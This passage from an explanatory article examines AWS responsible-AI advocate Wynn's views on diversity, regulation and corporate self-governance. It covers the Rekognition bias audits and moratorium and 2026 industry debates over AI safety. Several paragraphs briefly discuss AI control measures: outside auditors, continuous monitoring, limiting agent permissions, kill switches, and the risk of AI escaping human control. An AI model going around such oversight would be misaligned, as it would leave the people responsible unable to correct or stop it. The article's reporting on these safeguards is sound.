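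Reaching students early makes sense, but it may not change who builds AI unless the jobs change too. West and colleagues wrote in 2019 that decades of research on the "pipeline" from school to industry had brought no substantial progress in the AI industry's diversity. Almost half the women who went into technology eventually left it, more than double the rate for men. Better teaching won't fix the causes the researchers identified, which include harassment, unfair pay and workplace culture.

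By late 2025, Wynn was also talking about who gets to start a company. According to the host's summary of her Tech Talks Daily interview, she sees education and skills as just as important as model performance. She also described how Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Q, an AI assistant, help founders from underrepresented groups develop their ideas faster and with less technical knowledge. AWS works with start-up accelerators, community organisations and educational partners on this.

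This could avoid the need to convince an existing team, since a founder who knows a neglected group of customers can build for them directly. But these founders still need money and customers, and the summary has no figures on how many started a business or kept it going. AWS also has a commercial interest, because every founder who builds on Bedrock becomes a customer.

### Amazon's own diversity programmes

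Amazon began cutting back some of its diversity programmes in late 2024. In a December 16 memo, Candi Castleberry, a senior human resources executive, told employees that the company was "winding down outdated programs and materials" and aimed to finish by the end of the year. The news became public in January 2025, as activists were pressing American companies to drop such efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Is Halting Some of Its Diversity and Inclusion Programs* (2025).

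HR Dive reported that the memo followed a review of hundreds of programmes for their "effectiveness, impact, and ROI" (return on investment). Amazon would keep those with "proven outcomes". Fox Business' *Amazon trims back DEI initiatives, latest company to make cuts* reported that the company had also brought its separate employee groups under one structure and wanted programmes "open to all".

The company had previously publicised its progress for each group. In *An update from Amazon VP Candi Castleberry*, which covered the company's 2022 priorities, Castleberry reported that the number of women in senior technical jobs had risen by 66% and the number of senior Black leaders in the United States by 39%. Those are impressive increases, but without the starting numbers they don't show how diverse the senior ranks had become.

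The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Amazon did not specify which programmes it was ending, so outsiders can't tell whether the cuts affected the people who build its AI. Anyone defending a programme because it makes AI fairer would struggle to show "proven outcomes", since the best support for that claim comes from interviews. Wynn did not mention the cuts when she spoke to MENA Tech a year later, but she still warned that companies could "miss entire groups" of people their products should serve.

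## What does she say about regulation, and can companies govern themselves?

Most of what Wynn recommends is voluntary, so a company can drop it as easily as Amazon dropped some of its diversity programmes. In March 2023 she sorted AWS's customers by their reasons for taking up responsible AI. Some had already suffered a failure, some wanted to do the right thing, and others were waiting for a law.

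Advice will help least at companies that are waiting, because they have usually decided that responsible AI work isn't worth doing until someone requires it. A company that has been harmed by a failure knows why it needs to change, and one that wants to do right mainly needs methods.

Wynn also pointed to three sets of rules that could guide companies: a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act. The NIST framework was finished at the time, but ISO 42001 was still a draft and the EU AI Act was still a bill.

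### What happened to those rules

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation following it should assign responsibility for AI, work out whom a system could affect, measure the risks and then manage them. Use is voluntary and nobody checks compliance. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would remove material from the part of the framework closest to Wynn's argument.

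ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as clear roles, impact assessments and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. AWS obtained certification for Bedrock and a few other services in November 2024. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but a certified company can still sell a product that works badly for people with dark skin.

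The EU AI Act is the only one of the three with legal force. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. The largest fines are 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The act entered into force in August 2024, its bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, which gave companies that had waited for the law a reason to wait longer.

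Wynn told MENA Tech that some American states also have rules on automated decisions in hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and has prohibited uses that discriminate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

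An older New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. In practice, the law comes close to self-governance, because it leaves employers so much discretion over whether their tools fall under it that the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

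### Laws that need revising

In September 2023, after Senator Chuck Schumer held a forum on AI with technology executives and others, Wynn told Tech Brew that the forum's ideas were "a good start" and that the first laws probably wouldn't be perfect. She had missed the forum because of another speaking engagement, but Amazon sent other representatives. She wanted legislators to plan for revisions from the beginning, perhaps through working groups, and to write fair rules that didn't restrict access or innovation.

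By December 2025 she was more pessimistic about how quickly regulation could move. "I do not think regulation will ever keep pace with technology," she told MENA Tech, because passing a law takes longer than developing software. She was encouraged that many regulators were starting with harms to people and organisations instead of particular models or techniques, and called this approach more durable.

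The two statements are consistent, since a law about harm should need fewer revisions as technology changes. A ban on rejecting applicants because of their race applies equally to a simple scoring formula and to an AI agent that conducts interviews. But someone has to discover the harm first, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the employer treated other applicants. So regulators also tend to need rules about records and testing, which have to follow the technology more closely.

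The EU's experience supports Wynn's point about speed but also shows the limits of her remedy. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by use. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that could pose systemic risks. The law presumes a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a technical threshold that will quickly become outdated.

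AWS takes a similar position, supporting "risk-based regulatory frameworks" that protect civil rights and allow innovation to continue. Sasha Rubel, who also works on AI policy at AWS, put more weight on competition. She told ITPro that governments should simplify their rules and align them internationally so that Europe and the United Kingdom don't fall behind.

According to the host's notes for Tech Talks Daily, Wynn also thinks standards and legislation can lead to better results when they are informed by real-world capabilities. That is reasonable, since legislators can easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. But much of the knowledge about what is possible belongs to companies such as AWS, which would also have to pay to comply with stricter rules. Wynn was working in public policy at AWS by the time of the episode.

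### Her case for self-governance

Wynn told MENA Tech that AWS created its responsible AI strategy before many of the current laws were under discussion and uses it to guide how it develops technology. This is evidence that a company can start work on responsible AI without a legal deadline. It is weaker evidence of how strict the strategy is, because AWS chose the rules and can change them. Voluntary disclosures such as AI Service Cards have the same limitation, because AWS decides what to leave out.

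Her commercial argument is that irresponsible AI is expensive, because a company that releases a system customers find unfair, misleading or wrong damages its brand and loses their trust, on top of any fines. This incentive works best when customers can see the fault and go elsewhere. It is weaker in cases like lending, where an applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn why.

Wynn also told Tech Brew that one organisation's failure reduces people's trust in other providers and in the technology itself. This is a good argument for regulation. Suppose a failure would cost the industry $10 million in lost business, of which the careless company would bear $2 million. Spending $5 million to prevent it would be worthwhile for the industry but not for the company. Economists call the other $8 million an externality, and a rule that applies to every company is a standard way to make them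 take it into account.

She also argues that responsible AI gives a company "permission to say no". Her example was a moratorium on some uses of AI by law enforcement, including certain applications of computer vision. She said the company turned those uses down because it judged that the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits. She didn't name the product, but her description matches Amazon's 2020 moratorium on police use of Rekognition, an AWS service that analyses and compares faces.

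### The Rekognition moratorium

Outsiders had been documenting problems with Rekognition for about two years by then. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches.

The following January, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The paper tested how well commercial services could identify a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Rekognition's overall error rate was 8.7%, but it was wrong about 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, compared with 7.1% of the lighter-skinned women, 1.3% of the darker-skinned men and none of the lighter-skinned men.

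The researchers also retested systems from three companies that Buolamwini had named in an earlier audit. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Both companies had released new versions after the first audit. The improvements show that the industry could do better than Amazon had, though they don't prove that publicity caused the changes.

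Amazon disputed the findings. Matt Wood, then AWS's general manager for AI, wrote that the audit had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police would use facial recognition to match one face with another. He also said the researchers hadn't used the latest version. Amazon had run a newer version against a million faces and found no false matches at the 99% confidence threshold it recommended to police.

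Wood's distinction is fair, since a system can get someone's gender wrong and still match the right person. But the ACLU had tested matching, and the mistakes there also fell disproportionately on people of colour. The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%, and Amazon recommended a stricter one but didn't require it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold.

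Amazon kept selling the service to police. In spring 2019, dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter asking it to stop. That May, a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won about 2% of the vote.

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on June 10, 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States. IBM had said two days earlier that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced limits on police sales the day after Amazon's announcement. Amazon did not mention the audit or bias in its short statement. It said it had called for stronger regulation and hoped a year would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules.

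Wynn described a judgment about risk, while Amazon described a pause until legislators acted. Both explanations could be true, but outside pressure very probably decided the timing, because Amazon had known about the criticisms for two years and the politics changed in June 2020. The audit gave critics precise numbers to use when the protests came, but it didn't stop the sales by itself. There is no sign that Wynn took part in the decision, and she was only setting up her practice that year.

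Congress didn't act within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. The moratorium is narrower than the announcement suggested. Under AWS's terms of service, it covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people.

This mattered in January 2024, when the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an early-stage FBI project involving Rekognition. The project was intended to identify items such as weapons and nudity in images. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and said that nothing in the listing showed a violation. Amazon was probably right, based on the wording of its terms.

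The moratorium is a better example than most companies could offer. Amazon gave up police business, and Wynn was still citing the decision more than five years later. But Amazon acted only after critics had pressed for it for two years, and the company wrote the terms, interprets them and can end them at any time.

### Amazon's position in 2026

Amazon faced a bigger question about self-governance in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it. According to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta said instead that each company should assess and control its own risks.

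Amazon's response fell between the two. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said companies should release models only when they are ready and safe, which takes rigorous testing, but did not call for a slowdown. The spokesperson also expected industry and governments to find the right protections together. Amazon has a lot of money at stake on both sides of the argument. 李 reports that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

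On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising industry self-regulation.

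Amazon did not sign the accord, although Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The text set no penalties or timeline. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon was not among the companies named, so it has no obligation, even a moral one, to meet those dates.

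Amazon had already joined six other companies in making voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. It described these commitments as "aligned with" its existing approach. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, its own rules for its most capable models, sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The company tests for these abilities with automated benchmarks and with specialists, some from outside firms, who try to make the model do harm. Amazon told the OECD that it puts safeguards in place before it deploys any model that reaches a threshold.

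Amazon sets these thresholds itself and decides whether a model has reached one. The accord's outside auditors might provide a stronger check, but the companies will hire them, so the auditors' effectiveness depends largely on what they can see and publish.

In a blog post on November 23, AWS chief executive Matt Garman compared a "kill switch" for AI to a car's emergency brake, a last resort that nobody relies on as their main protection. Bensinger (2026) reports in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety* that Garman wanted developers to stress-test their controls, monitor models continuously and give an AI agent no more permissions than the person operating it. Garman said acting responsibly might even mean halting production of new models while competitors carried on.

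Garman and Wynn agree that safety should be designed into a system from the beginning, but they disagree somewhat about trust. Garman wrote that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions" and that engineers earn it by controlling what a system can do. In 2023, Wynn told Tech Brew that one way to build trust was to communicate a strategy that commits the company to safe, inclusive and responsible AI. She paired this with transparency about how services perform, which is easier to check than a commitment. Garman was also writing about how to control AI models and agents, while Wynn was answering a question about a poll on public trust in business.

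### Catastrophic risk

Amazon's framework and Garman's post deal with dangers that Wynn's interviews leave out. Her interviews with Tech Brew and MENA Tech and the published notes for her Tech Talks Daily episode don't mention AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. They concentrate on bias, truthfulness, privacy and lost trust. When MENA Tech asked about the biggest risks in how organisations use AI, and about deepfakes in particular, she named the belief that a company has to choose between responsibility and innovation.

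Neither interviewer asked Wynn about catastrophic risks and she didn't raise them, so it is unclear whether she thinks they are small, serious or outside her job. Both conversations also took place before the public argument of 2026. She expressed her preference for rules based on harms when asked how regulation could keep up with AI, and she did not say how such rules should deal with a harm that nobody could repair.
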